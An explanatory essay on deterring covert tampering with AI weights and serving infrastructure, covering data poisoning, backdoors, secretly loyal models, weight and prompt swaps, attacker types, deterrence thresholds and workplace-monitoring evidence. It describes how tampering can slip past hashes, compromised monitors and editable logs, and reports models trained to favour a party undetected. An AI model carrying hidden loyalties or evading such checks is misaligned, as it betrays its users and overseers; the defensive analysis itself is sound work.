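# Deterring covert tampering with AI model weights and serving infrastructure

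## What covert tampering is and how it can be discouraged

Covert tampering is an unauthorised change, meant to go unnoticed, to an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) or to its serving infrastructure (the computers, software and instructions that run it for users). Either kind of change gives the tamperer influence over what the model does for everyone who relies on it. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a 2026 summary of a paper on one form of covert tampering, those users already include millions of military personnel on classified networks, and AI companies that use their models to help develop the next ones.

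A company can protect a model with barriers that stop an unauthorised change, or with checks that reveal one after it has happened. Barriers get in the way of everyday work. Two-person approval, for example, requires a second authorised person for every change, so an engineer with an urgent fix has to wait for a colleague. Checks usually interfere less. A company could rely on them where barriers are slow or expensive, provided the prospect of discovery discourages tamperers well enough. Otherwise, the company will find out only after someone has altered its model.

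### The path of one request

Suppose an official at a finance ministry pastes a draft contract into a chat assistant and asks it to find the contract's weak points. A program in a data centre adds her message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user's message. Anyone who can edit those instructions can steer the whole service's answers without changing the model. The program may also fetch documents from a store or give the model access to tools such as a search engine. In his October 2025 essay *Secretly loyal AIs*, the researcher Dave Banerjee pointed out that these added components may receive less oversight than the model itself.

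The combined text then goes to one of many machines that hold a copy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research institute RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are very large files, which the machines load from storage. A swap means replacing the approved file with an altered one, or replacing an approved system prompt. Serving software on each machine uses the weights and the text to produce the answer piece by piece, so a change to that software can alter the answers without changing any weights.

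A monitoring program may screen the answer before it reaches the official. The monitor is often a model too, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training systems could compromise both the monitor and the model it checks. Finally, the system logs what happened. Someone who can edit the log can erase the traces of a change made anywhere else on the path, so defenders want a tamper-evident log, in which a later deletion or alteration can be detected.

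Someone can also tamper with a model earlier than any of these points, by slipping material into the training data, which changes the weights before anyone has approved them. The usual way to detect swapped weights is to compare hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The company records the hash of the approved weights and compares it with the hash of the weights in service. Attestation, a hardware-signed record of which software the hardware has loaded, allows a similar comparison for the serving software. But if the tampering happened through the training data, the hashes still match, because the weights the company approved were already altered.

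### Theft, sabotage and subversion

Stealing a model and altering it are different offences that need different defences. Information security has long distinguished between confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping things unaltered) and availability (keeping things running), and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. Copying a model's weights breaches confidentiality, but the original model keeps serving users as before. Tampering with the model breaches integrity and doesn't require taking any data out, so strict limits on outgoing data do little to prevent it.

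Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is the most neglected of the three. Outages cost revenue, so companies look after availability without prompting. For confidentiality, there is RAND's framework, which RAND (2026) has since extended to algorithmic secrets, the methods behind a model. Integrity had no comparable account of threats, security levels and defences. Confidentiality and integrity problems also worsen each other. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, points out that a company whose secrets have leaked is open to better-informed sabotage.

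Detection can do more to deter tampering than theft, at least in principle. A thief has the full benefit once he has taken a copy of the weights, and catching him a month later does not undo that. A tamperer usually has to leave the altered model in service for some time to get what he wants, and during that time the evidence remains on the victim's own machines.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. Ordinary performance tests tend to expose sabotage. Among forms of subversion, a steady political bias is fairly easy to find, since evaluators can keep asking about politically sensitive subjects until it shows. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, can go unnoticed in testing, and Banerjee and Aarne think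 basic backdoors are already feasible. They consider the most serious form to be a sophisticated secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's goals across many situations without a trigger. They judged that current models could not scheme in this way but might soon be able to.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses "secret loyalty" more broadly, to mean any model whose outputs advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The beneficiary might be a hostile state or an executive of the company that built the model. By this definition, narrow secret loyalties already exist, at least in the laboratory. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports an experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who trained open models of the Qwen-2.5 family to favour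 a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from normal ones when given a realistic amount of help. This kind of subversion benefits the attacker only while it goes unnoticed, so its value depends directly on how good the checks are.

### Which route is easiest

Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route for tampering. An outsider can place material where a company will later collect it, without breaking in. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the outsider cannot control whether the material survives filtering or has the intended effect. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private datasets used later in training generally requires inside access, and probably works more often.

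They give other routes lower priority because those are easier to detect. Developers can spot crude damage to the weights, for instance, by checking against the snapshots and test results they save during training. The exception is swaps, of system prompts as well as weights, which do worry them. To detect swaps, they propose signing approved versions and comparing hashes periodically while the model is in service, and to prevent them, requiring several people to authorise a deployment.

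Tom Davidson gives swaps a larger role. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, January 2026), which he calls a rough research note, he sorts companies by which of three measures they have in place.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent swaps of widely deployed weights or prompts | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Audit the trained model for hidden aims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
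| Track all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |

Davidson suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C. If so, he argues, an attacker's easiest path is probably to swap the approved model for a disloyal one that the auditors have never seen, rather than to poison data. He also thinks machine learning research can do little about such swaps beyond demonstrating the danger, because preventing them is purely a matter of information security.

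Banerjee had taken a different view three months earlier. In *Secretly loyal AIs*, he wrote that tampering with the stored weights of a company's main internal model would be quite difficult and would likely be discovered, and he guessed that an insider would do better to persuade colleagues to adopt the altered model openly. Neither man had inspected a company's systems and published what he found, so both views are informed guesses about practices that companies mostly keep to themselves. The views are also partly compatible, because Davidson is comparing a swap with a sophisticated poisoning attack, and a swap can be difficult but still easier than that. They mainly disagree about whether anyone at the company would notice. Banerjee's estimate is reasonable if someone routinely compares the weights in service with the approved ones, and Davidson's is reasonable if nobody does.

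### Four attackers

An insider is a person with legitimate access to the systems concerned. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes the US government's definition of insider threat, which covers people who use that access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly"; covert tampering is done wittingly. Three types of insider and one type of outsider need separate treatment because they fear different things.

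| Attacker | Access | Likely aim | Cost of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved employee | What the job allows | Revenge, or a cause | Dismissal, lawsuits, prosecution |
| Recruited employee | The same, with a foreign service's help | The recruiter's aims | Prosecution under espionage law |
| Executive | Authority to override security controls | Personal power | The same in law, but with influence over any internal inquiry |
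| Foreign state | Intrusion, suppliers, recruits | Intelligence, military or political advantage | Diplomatic damage, sanctions, retaliation |

The legal threat varies more than the table suggests. Banerjee and Aarne note that the American Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably charge an employee acting alone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested that law against someone who used authorized access to subvert a model. Executives pose a different difficulty because they can pass off unusual access as a business need and pressure the people who review it. Junior researchers have no power over an inquiry, but their daily hands-on access attracts little attention.

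Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. Their list also includes terrorist organisations, which they think less able to succeed, and AI systems that have developed their own aims. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* treats such systems as a new kind of insider. The comparison here excludes them because dismissal and prison would not deter them. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), Banerjee named company leaders and states as his chief worries. These rankings are based on reasoning about motive and access, not on a count of cases.

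Banerjee expects attackers to wait until models can carry out AI research themselves, because a loyalty planted then could pass from each model to its successor, while one planted earlier risks exposure for little gain. Forethought also expects the danger to become serious at about that stage. If they are right, a low count of incidents so far is poor evidence that existing safeguards deter anyone, since attackers may have held off because tampering was not yet worth the risk.

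### What detection can do

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act through the penalty that follows, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Barriers work by denial, but detection can serve either purpose. If a company compares hashes every hour and restores the approved weights at once when they differ, an attacker who needs a week of altered answers to gain anything won't benefit, even if nobody ever identifies him. This is early detection, which means detection before the attacker has obtained the benefit he sought. Detection after the week is up can only support punishment.

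Banerjee's stated goal in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is to make planting a secret loyalty hard enough, and the consequences of getting caught severe enough, to deter a rational attacker, even if planting one remains possible. This requires a credible ability to detect tampering and a credible response to it. How severe the consequences must be, and how credible the detection and response, depends on what the attacker stands to gain, weighed against the chance and consequences of discovery.

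Detection deters tampering only if potential tamperers believe beforehand that they might be caught, so even an excellent check has no deterrent effect if nobody knows about it. Detection also allows repair, which doesn't require publicity or identifying the culprit. A company that finds its weights have been swapped can restore the approved weights from a clean copy within the hour.

Attribution, or establishing who carried out an act, is harder. A mismatched hash proves that a file has changed but doesn't identify who changed it. To find out, the company needs logs that tie actions to people and that the culprit could not edit. Identifying an individual has lasting value because the company can dismiss him and other companies can refuse to hire him. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* concedes that attribution is less effective against states, which are hard to prosecute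 and hard to expel fully from a network. Naming a state makes tampering less attractive to it but doesn't remove it from the network.

Whether detection can replace barriers therefore depends on two questions. One is whether detection prevents as many attempts as barriers do. Evidence on this is bound to be thin, because people who decide against tampering leave no trace, and neither do those who succeed undetected. Banerjee similarly observes that the most successful sabotage operations by states are the ones nobody hears about, since victims dislike publicity and attackers have no reason to seek it.

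Detection and barriers may not prevent the same amount of harm, even if they prevent the same number of people from tampering. Suppose a hundred people would each tamper with an unprotected model. At one company barriers stop ninety-five of them, and at another, well-known checks persuade ninety-five not to try. The five who remain at the second company are not afraid of being exposed, and are more likely to include a foreign state or a chief executive than a disgruntled engineer. They may well be the five who could do the most damage. However, the second company will probably catch them eventually, whereas the first, if it has barriers and no checks, may never learn that anyone got through.

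So the value of detecting tampering depends heavily on how fast the harm occurs. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a hypothetical case, set in late 2028, in which Chinese intelligence subverts a widely used coding model and the company discovers it nine months after release. By then all the code the model has written is suspect, and restoring a clean model doesn't fix that code. Discovery on the first day would have prevented nearly all of this damage, but it would help much less against an attacker who needed the altered model for only one afternoon.

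## Calculating when the risk of being caught is enough

A defender who relies on checks needs to know how likely discovery must be to deter a given attacker. Economists' standard way of working this out comes from Gary Becker, who proposed in 1968 that crime be treated as an ordinary choice under risk, in which a person offends if he expects to gain more than he would by spending his time and resources on something else. In the same article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), he argued that criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than in their basic motivation.

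Becker's formula has two outcomes. With some probability the authorities convict the offender, who ends up with the income from the offence minus the punishment. Otherwise he keeps the income and goes unpunished. For someone who cares only about the average result, the offence is worth the income minus the chance of conviction times the punishment. Becker counts psychological rewards as income and converts prison and other penalties into their monetary equivalent.

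In both outcomes the offender keeps what he gained. This assumption fits a thief who has spent the money before the police arrive, but a defender who finds altered weights quickly can take the gain away. A model of covert tampering has to cover offenders who lose some or all of the gain when caught, and attempts that fail and so earn nothing. Klick and Mungan (2014) extended Becker's model to both cases in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*.

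### Three conditions

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | Benefit to the attacker if the tampering works |
| C | Cost of trying, which he pays whatever happens |
| d | Chance that the defender detects the tampering |
| a | Chance of attribution once the defender has detected it |
| S | Sanction, meaning everything it costs the attacker to be identified |
| q | Chance that a barrier blocks the attempt |

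Becker's single probability of conviction becomes d multiplied by a. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a series of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and then the chance of conviction after arrest. He notes that equal changes in each need not deter equally, which is a reason to keep d and a separate. He adds that the disapproval of friends and family, and the loss of social and economic standing, can far exceed the legal penalty, and that an arrest alone may trigger them. An employee's S therefore includes substantial losses that can come before any trial.

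Late detection is Becker's own case. The attacker has already obtained B by the time anyone notices. He has paid C, and he suffers S only if the defender both detects the tampering and identifies him. Doing nothing would have earned him zero, so an attempt does not pay if

B − daS − C ≤ 0, which means d must be at least (B − C) / aS.

With early detection, he obtains B only if nobody catches the change in time, which has probability 1 − d. The attempt does not pay if

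(1 − d)B − daS − C ≤ 0, which means d must be at least (B − C) / (B + aS).

A barrier that blocks an attempt without anyone noticing costs the attacker the benefit but exposes him to no sanction. The attempt does not pay if

(1 − q)B − C ≤ 0, which means q must be at least (B − C) / B.

All the fractions have the same numerator, the attacker's profit if everything goes right. The denominator is what he loses when the defence works. With early detection, he loses the benefit and also faces the expected sanction, so deterring him always takes a lower probability than with late detection. It also takes a lower probability than with unnoticed blocking, provided he expects any sanction.

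Whether detection comes early or late depends on how long the attacker needs the tampering to go unnoticed. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case, detection after nine months was late because Chinese intelligence had already used the coding model's flaws to enter financial and military systems. It would have been early if the attacker had needed the altered model for two years.

### A worked example

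Suppose tampering would bring an attacker a benefit of 100 and cost 5 to attempt. These figures are invented, and the units don't matter because multiplying B, C and S by the same number leaves every threshold unchanged. An insider faces an 80% chance of attribution after detection and a sanction of 300. A foreign state faces a 30% chance of attribution and a sanction of 20.

For the insider, the expected sanction after detection is 0.8 × 300 = 240. Early detection therefore deters him if its probability is at least 95 / 340, or about 28%, and late detection if its probability is at least 95 / 240, or about 40%. For the state, the expected sanction is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the probability of early detection has to reach 95 / 106, or about 90%.

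| Defence | Chance needed to deter the insider | Chance needed to deter the state |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | 28% | 90% |
| Late detection | 40% | None is enough |
| Unnoticed blocking | 95% | 95% |

Late detection cannot deter the state, because the required probability would be 95 / 6, or nearly 1,600%. Even if the defender caught and correctly named the state every time, the state would gain 100, spend 5 and lose 20 to the penalty, for a net gain of 75.

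Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011) call an inequality of this kind a "no-crime condition" in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*. They show that when the penalty exceeds the benefit, detection doesn't have to be certain to deter. Their model can also describe an agent who misuses his principal's facilities to earn more than his agreed reward, much like the insider. In the example, the insider's penalty easily exceeds his benefit, but the state's does not.

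### Blocks that somebody notices

The 95% for blocking assumes that nobody notices the failed attempt, so it favors checks over barriers, at least against insiders, less strongly than it appears to. With two-person approval, for instance, a colleague sees the proposed change and can report it as well as refuse it.

If the company notices every block and investigates it just as it would investigate a detected change, the attacker loses the benefit and also risks the sanction. The attempt then does not pay if

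(1 − q)B − qaS − C ≤ 0.

This is the early-detection condition with q in place of d. A noticed block gives the attacker the same payoffs as early detection, so the insider's threshold falls from 95% to 28%. The state's threshold falls only to 90%, because the state has little to fear from exposure. A company with good barriers can therefore get much more deterrence from them, at least against its own staff, by recording blocked attempts and following them up.

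The two defences still differ for the company and its users. A block keeps the altered model out of service, while early detection may leave people using it for an hour or a day. The attacker's payoffs may also differ in practice, because an employer or a court might punish someone less if their change never took effect. Klick and Mungan allow for this by making the sanction for a failed attempt a fraction of the full one. If that fraction is a half, the insider's threshold for a noticed block rises to 43%. It also rises to 43% if the full sanction applies but the company notices only half of its blocks.

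### Which input decides the result

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Insider, early | Insider, late | State, early | State, late | Either, unnoticed block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 40% | 90% | None | 95% |
| Benefit doubled to 200 | 44% | 81% | 95% | None | 98% |
| Cost raised to 20 | 24% | 33% | 75% | None | 80% |
| Cost raised to 50 | 15% | 21% | 47% | None | 50% |
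| Chance of attribution halved | 43% | 79% | 92% | None | 95% |
| Sanction doubled | 16% | 20% | 85% | None | 95% |

Attribution and the sanction matter most for the insider, particularly if detection comes late. If the company's chance of identifying him falls below about 32%, late detection cannot deter him, however reliable it is. So a company that relies on periodic reviews of old records to deter its staff has to be good at tracing actions to individuals.

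The same improvements do very little against the state. Perfect attribution would lower its early-detection threshold only to 79%, and late detection would deter it only if the sanction rose from 20 to about 317. Raising C, the cost of trying, helps much more. A barrier can do this even if it eventually fails, since an attacker who needs months of work and several recruits to get past it has a much higher C than one who needs a stolen password.

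Timing matters even more. Detection often comes between early and late, after the attacker has had part of the benefit. If detection takes away a share f of that benefit, the denominator becomes fB + aS. An insider who loses half is deterred by a 33% chance of being caught, not far from the early figure. Even certain detection deters the state only if it loses at least 89% of the benefit, so a check that always works but takes too long will not deter it.

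Becker's reasoning suggests that a company could leave detection weak and make the punishment very severe, because looking for offenders costs money and a harsher penalty may cost little more than a mild one. But with a 5% chance of late detection, the insider's sanction would have to be 2,375, about eight times the figure in the example. Companies can dismiss and sue people, but they depend on the law for anything harsher. Dhami and al-Nowaihi list several reasons why legal systems stop well short of the extreme penalties in the theory: offenders can't pay more than they own, courts sometimes convict the innocent, and the public may not accept a punishment it considers unfair.

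The inputs will also change. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that training a secret loyalty into a model will probably be too hard for one researcher without substantial help from AI. If so, C is high for that kind of tampering now and will fall as AI systems get better at research. (C is presumably much lower for editing a system prompt.) Banerjee and Aarne expect the incentive to tamper to grow as models become more capable, which raises B. Both changes raise the thresholds, so a chance of detection that deters someone this year may not deter them in two years.

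### How far to trust the thresholds

The conditions treat the probabilities as known. In practice the attacker acts on his own estimates of them, and Becker said his approach does not assume perfect knowledge. The defender has the harder problem because he has to estimate both the real probabilities and what the attacker believes they are.

There is very little evidence to base either estimate on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding concerns theft rather than tampering, but it illustrates the difficulty. Without a record of attempts, nobody can calculate what share of them the defenders caught. Rough estimates can still settle some questions. If a company believes its early detection works between 20% and 60% of the time, it can't tell whether that rate deters the insider in the example,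 but it can be fairly confident that the rate doesn't deter the state.

The thresholds also assume that the attacker is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average outcome. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. The expected sentence is the same. In Becker's model, though, a person who dislikes risk fears the smaller chance of ten years more, and a person who enjoys risk fears it less.

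Most people also feel losses more strongly than gains. Dhami and al-Nowaihi report Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's estimate that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Applying that weight to the insider's losses, and changing nothing else, lowers his threshold from 28% to 15% for early detection and from 40% to 21% for late detection. The neutral figures may therefore overstate how high the risk of being caught must be to deter ordinary employees. Late detection still doesn't deter the state, which gains whether or not it is caught.

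People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Dhami and al-Nowaihi plot an illustrative curve on which a 10% chance gets about as much weight as a 22% chance should. An attacker with a 10% chance of getting away with tampering may therefore find it more tempting than the odds justify.

Many studies of crime find that offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Becker concluded that such offenders must like risk. If so, these thresholds would be too low, because risk-lovers are harder to deter. Klick and Mungan show that this conclusion doesn't follow. Where detection takes away the gain, a higher chance of detection reduces the offender's expected payoff through both the lost gain and the penalty, while a higher penalty reduces it only through the penalty. In the example, a 1% proportional increase in the chance of early detection reduces the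 insider's expected payoff about 1.4 times as much as a 1% increase in the sanction, and the state's nearly 18 times as much, even though both attackers are assumed to be risk-neutral. *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences* adds other explanations that don't involve a taste for risk, including stigma and discounting of the future.

All three conditions describe a single attempt, but an attacker whose failures go unnoticed can try again, so a 95% barrier is weaker than it looks.

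The most doubtful step may be putting B, C and S on one scale. Becker measures the cost of a prison sentence as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value he places on his lost freedom, so the same sentence costs more to someone who could earn more. By that measure, a well-paid AI researcher has a lot to lose. But it's hard to say what revenge is worth to an aggrieved employee, or what a cause is worth to someone who would go to prison for it. An executive who hopes to gain lasting personal power might put the benefit at 1,000 instead of 100. With the insider's other figures unchanged, the chance of early detection would have to reach 80% to deter him, and late detection could not deter him. In this example, the guess about B affects the result more than anything the company could measure about its own checks.

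### The attackers who remain

Because people differ in all these respects, the same checks deter some and not others. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) uses these differences to derive a crime rate from Becker's model, as the share of the population who still expect to be better off offending. A company could use the same method to estimate what share of its potential tamperers it deters.

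None of the three conditions includes the harm to anyone else, so the share of attackers deterred doesn't measure how much harm the company has avoided. Suppose a company faces nineteen insiders and one state, all with the payoffs in the example, and its early detection works half the time. This deters every insider but not the state, so the company has deterred 95% of its potential attackers. If each insider would have done 10 units of harm and the state would do 1,000, deterrence has prevented only 16% of the total harm. If those two figures were swapped, it would have prevented almost all of it.

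Early detection would also interrupt about half of the state's attempts, which would limit the harm but deter no one. Late detection would not reduce the state's 1,000 units at all, even though the company could accurately report that it had deterred nineteen of twenty attackers.

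## How ordinary insiders respond to monitoring

The nineteen insiders in the last example all gave up tampering because the odds were against them. Real employees may not weigh the odds so carefully. Few cases of staff interfering with AI models have become public, so most of the evidence on how people respond to monitoring comes from ordinary crime and petty dishonesty at work.

### Catching people and punishing them

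Criminologists have long believed that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity. Nagin argues more narrowly that the certainty of getting caught is what deters, rather than the severity of the legal consequences. His best evidence comes from sudden changes in policing unrelated to the crime rate. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crime rose sharply. When the terrorism alert level went up in Washington in 2002 and 2003, police reportedly put 50% more officers around the Mall, and Klick and Tabarrok found that crime there fell. In a randomised experiment by Sherman and Weisburd, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime spots, and calls about crime dropped by 6% to 13%.

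The evidence on severity is more mixed. Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. Helland and Tabarrok found that Californians who faced 25 years or more for their next serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than a similar group who did not face that penalty. But Raphael and Ludwig saw no apparent effect from much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Lee and McCrary, and separately Hjalmarsson, found no convincing evidence that offending drops at the age when adult courts take over from juvenile ones.

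So the effect of a harsher penalty ranges from none to substantial, depending on the penalty and the people. Nagin attributes this to diminishing returns, since a short sentence deters much better than none, but adding years to an already long one achieves little. He also points out that people in the fines experiment who didn't pay were nearly certain to be jailed. For certainty to deter, the consequence has to be unpleasant, though it need not be drastic.

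The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes an earlier essay by Nagin, describes the chance of getting caught as a "vastly more effective" deterrent than even draconian punishment. Nearly all the evidence that certainty of punishment deters concerns the chance of apprehension, and Nagin says the research doesn't address whether making prison more likely after apprehension deters anyone. A company therefore can't conclude that what happens to the people it catches doesn't matter.

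The evidence also supports some kinds of detection more than others. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, whose presence persuades people not to offend, and he finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. He adds that better investigation probably doesn't raise the risk of apprehension much. An officer outside a shop may well interrupt a burglary as well as arrest the burglar, so he resembles early detection and, to some extent, a barrier. A quarterly review of old access logs is much more like an investigation.

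When the Danish police disappeared, fraud rose less than robbery, which suggests that visible policing had done less to prevent fraud. Covert tampering is more like fraud than robbery, since the offender expects nobody to notice it. To deter him, a company has to persuade him that its checks would detect the change, and a general impression of strict security may not do that.

### What people believe about the risk

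An employee deciding whether to tamper doesn't know the true chance of detection. He can judge it only from what colleagues say, what the company announces and what he has seen happen to others. Often he doesn't know the penalties either. The National Institute of Justice says that harsher laws do little to deter crime partly because criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes.

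Researchers have tried to measure perceived risk directly by asking people how likely they think they are to get caught. They also ask whether people have offended or intend to. According to Nagin, those who see a higher risk report less offending and less intention to offend. This supports the idea that perceived risk matters, but it is weak evidence of causation. Someone who has broken rules for years without consequences has good reason to think the risk is low, so his low estimate may be a result of his offending. People's stated intentions may also differ from what they would do. An employee might truthfully say in a survey that she would ignore a password rule if nobody checked, but few people planning sabotage would admit it on a company questionnaire, and many with no such plans can't say what they would do after a bad year.

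Surveys are more useful for finding out what staff believe about the checks, such as whether anyone compares the weights in service with the approved ones. But a small correction to those beliefs may not be enough to deter staff. In Hjalmarsson's data, young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by an average of 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority, and their reported behaviour didn't clearly change.

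Certainty of punishment probably matters for AI researchers too, though the size of its effect may differ from that found among offenders. If offenders respond more to certainty than to severity because they like risk, as Becker inferred, they are an unusual group, and cautious professionals with careers to protect might respond to severity at least as strongly. But the last section's other explanations, that people who are caught lose their gain and their social standing, don't depend on liking risk, and the loss of standing applies especially well to professionals.

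### Audits of village roads

Workplace experiments come closer to the situation of an insider who has a job to lose. One of the largest, *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), covered 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The average project cost about $8,900. Before construction began, officials in 283 randomly chosen villages were told that the government's audit agency would certainly audit them. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4%.

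To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour had cost, and compared that with what each village claimed to have spent. About 28% of the money for the roads was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages certain of one. Olken puts the reduction at roughly eight percentage points, or 30% of the original level. His estimates range from about five to nine points depending on the statistical method, and the lowest is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

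The reduction came from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first audit. To make the threat believable, Olken had the agency send letters and auditors visit one village in each district group early on.

Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money still went missing. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were faulty procedures and missing paperwork, such as purchases without receipts. These were suspicious but didn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. In terms of the earlier formulas, the chance of an inspection was 100%, but the chance of detection was lower and the chance of a serious sanction lower still. The same can happen at an AI company that reviews every change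 to its serving software if the reviewers can't tell a malicious change from a careless one.

The penalty mattered too. Where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad report, Olken's estimates imply that audits that were sure to happen would have cut the missing share to about 6%. Officials facing audits also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check. Olken allows that relatives may have been better workers, but the pattern is consistent with officials replacing a monitored form of corruption with an unmonitored one.

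Olken also tried to turn villagers into monitors. His team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. The share of money that went missing barely changed overall. Missing wages fell but missing materials didn't, and Olken suggests this was because workers had a direct interest in their pay, while nobody in particular lost out from a thin layer of gravel. A company that expects colleagues to report tampering may have the same problem. Engineers will investigate a fault that ruins their own training run, but they have less reason to look for a slight bias in a model's answers to the public, because it harms none of them individually.

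### Theft in restaurants

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants in five chains that installed software to detect theft by waiters and bartenders. The software searched sales records for well-known patterns of theft and sent managers a weekly report naming the people responsible. The vendor also ran it on records from before the installation, without showing managers the results, so the researchers could compare theft before and after.

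Theft that the software could identify fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The effect grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although not every restaurant had data for all three months. Nearly all the improvement came from the same employees behaving differently. The later journal version of *Cleaning House* repeats this conclusion. Most managers were reluctant to dismiss thieves, because training replacements takes time and money, and instead announced the software or let word of it get around. Employees with a record of theft did leave more often than others, but rarely in the two weeks after a report named them, which suggests that they chose to go.

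The restaurants got the software in an order set by the installation team's schedule, not at random. Pierce and colleagues argue that this order was unrelated to the level of theft, and they found little connection between a restaurant's installation date and the amount of theft beforehand. To check that the method wasn't creating effects by itself, they reran the analysis with randomly assigned installation dates and almost never found an effect. The larger weakness is that the software also supplied the measure of theft. It flagged only cases too blatant for the employee to defend, so a waiter who learned what it looked for and changed his methods would appear to have stopped stealing.

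Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, far more than measured theft fell. Pierce and colleagues think that employees who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, though a large fall in hidden theft would also explain part of the rise. Neither explanation fits a workforce that simply switched to methods of theft the software missed, so the rise is somewhat reassuring.

Pierce and colleagues also describe an earlier field experiment by Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) in call centres, where employees could report donations that nobody had promised. When the risk of an audit went up, some of them reported fewer false donations. The researchers controlled the audits themselves, which is an advantage over the restaurant study.

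Monitoring in both the villages and the restaurants relied mainly on detecting dishonesty after the fact. Waiters had already pocketed the money when the weekly report arrived, and the final auditors came after the road was finished. Formal punishment was uncommon in both settings. The threat of exposure still reduced dishonesty by between a fifth and a third, which is more than a pessimist would predict from such weak penalties but far below the 95% in the last section's example.

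### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with the training of an AI model (Fortune, 2024). The intern was Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. It dismissed him in August.

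People on social media put the damage at more than $10 million. ByteDance called such reports exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its official projects or public services. Tian denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him, according to *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* (2024), a report on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. ByteDance had at first left discipline to his university. A person inside the company told Chinese media that it decided to sue because he accepted no blame and it wanted to prevent similar incidents.

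ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The court has since found that Tian breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of what ByteDance had asked for, and deprived him of all his internship wages, according to *挑战李飞飞*, an October 2026 item in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed a Bloomberg report. Tian now says he was wrong. He says he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and he describes this as retaliation. That is much less than two months of malicious code changes, and the breach-of-contract finding is compatible with either version.

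Tian had some reason to expect to get away with it. Training runs often fail or give erratic results for innocent reasons, so a saboteur can hope that colleagues will blame a bug. According to an unconfirmed account in 聯合新聞網, ByteDance's engineers saw results swing up and down but did not find the cause. But only a limited number of people can have had access to the project, and a dispute over resources would have given investigators an obvious place to start. If he did everything ByteDance alleged, his chance of being caught was probably low on any one day but much higher over two months.

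The likely penalty must have looked small to the intern as well. Interns have no long career at the company to lose, and The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) noted that suing an intern, and for so much, was unusual in China, so he could hardly have expected an 8-million-yuan claim.

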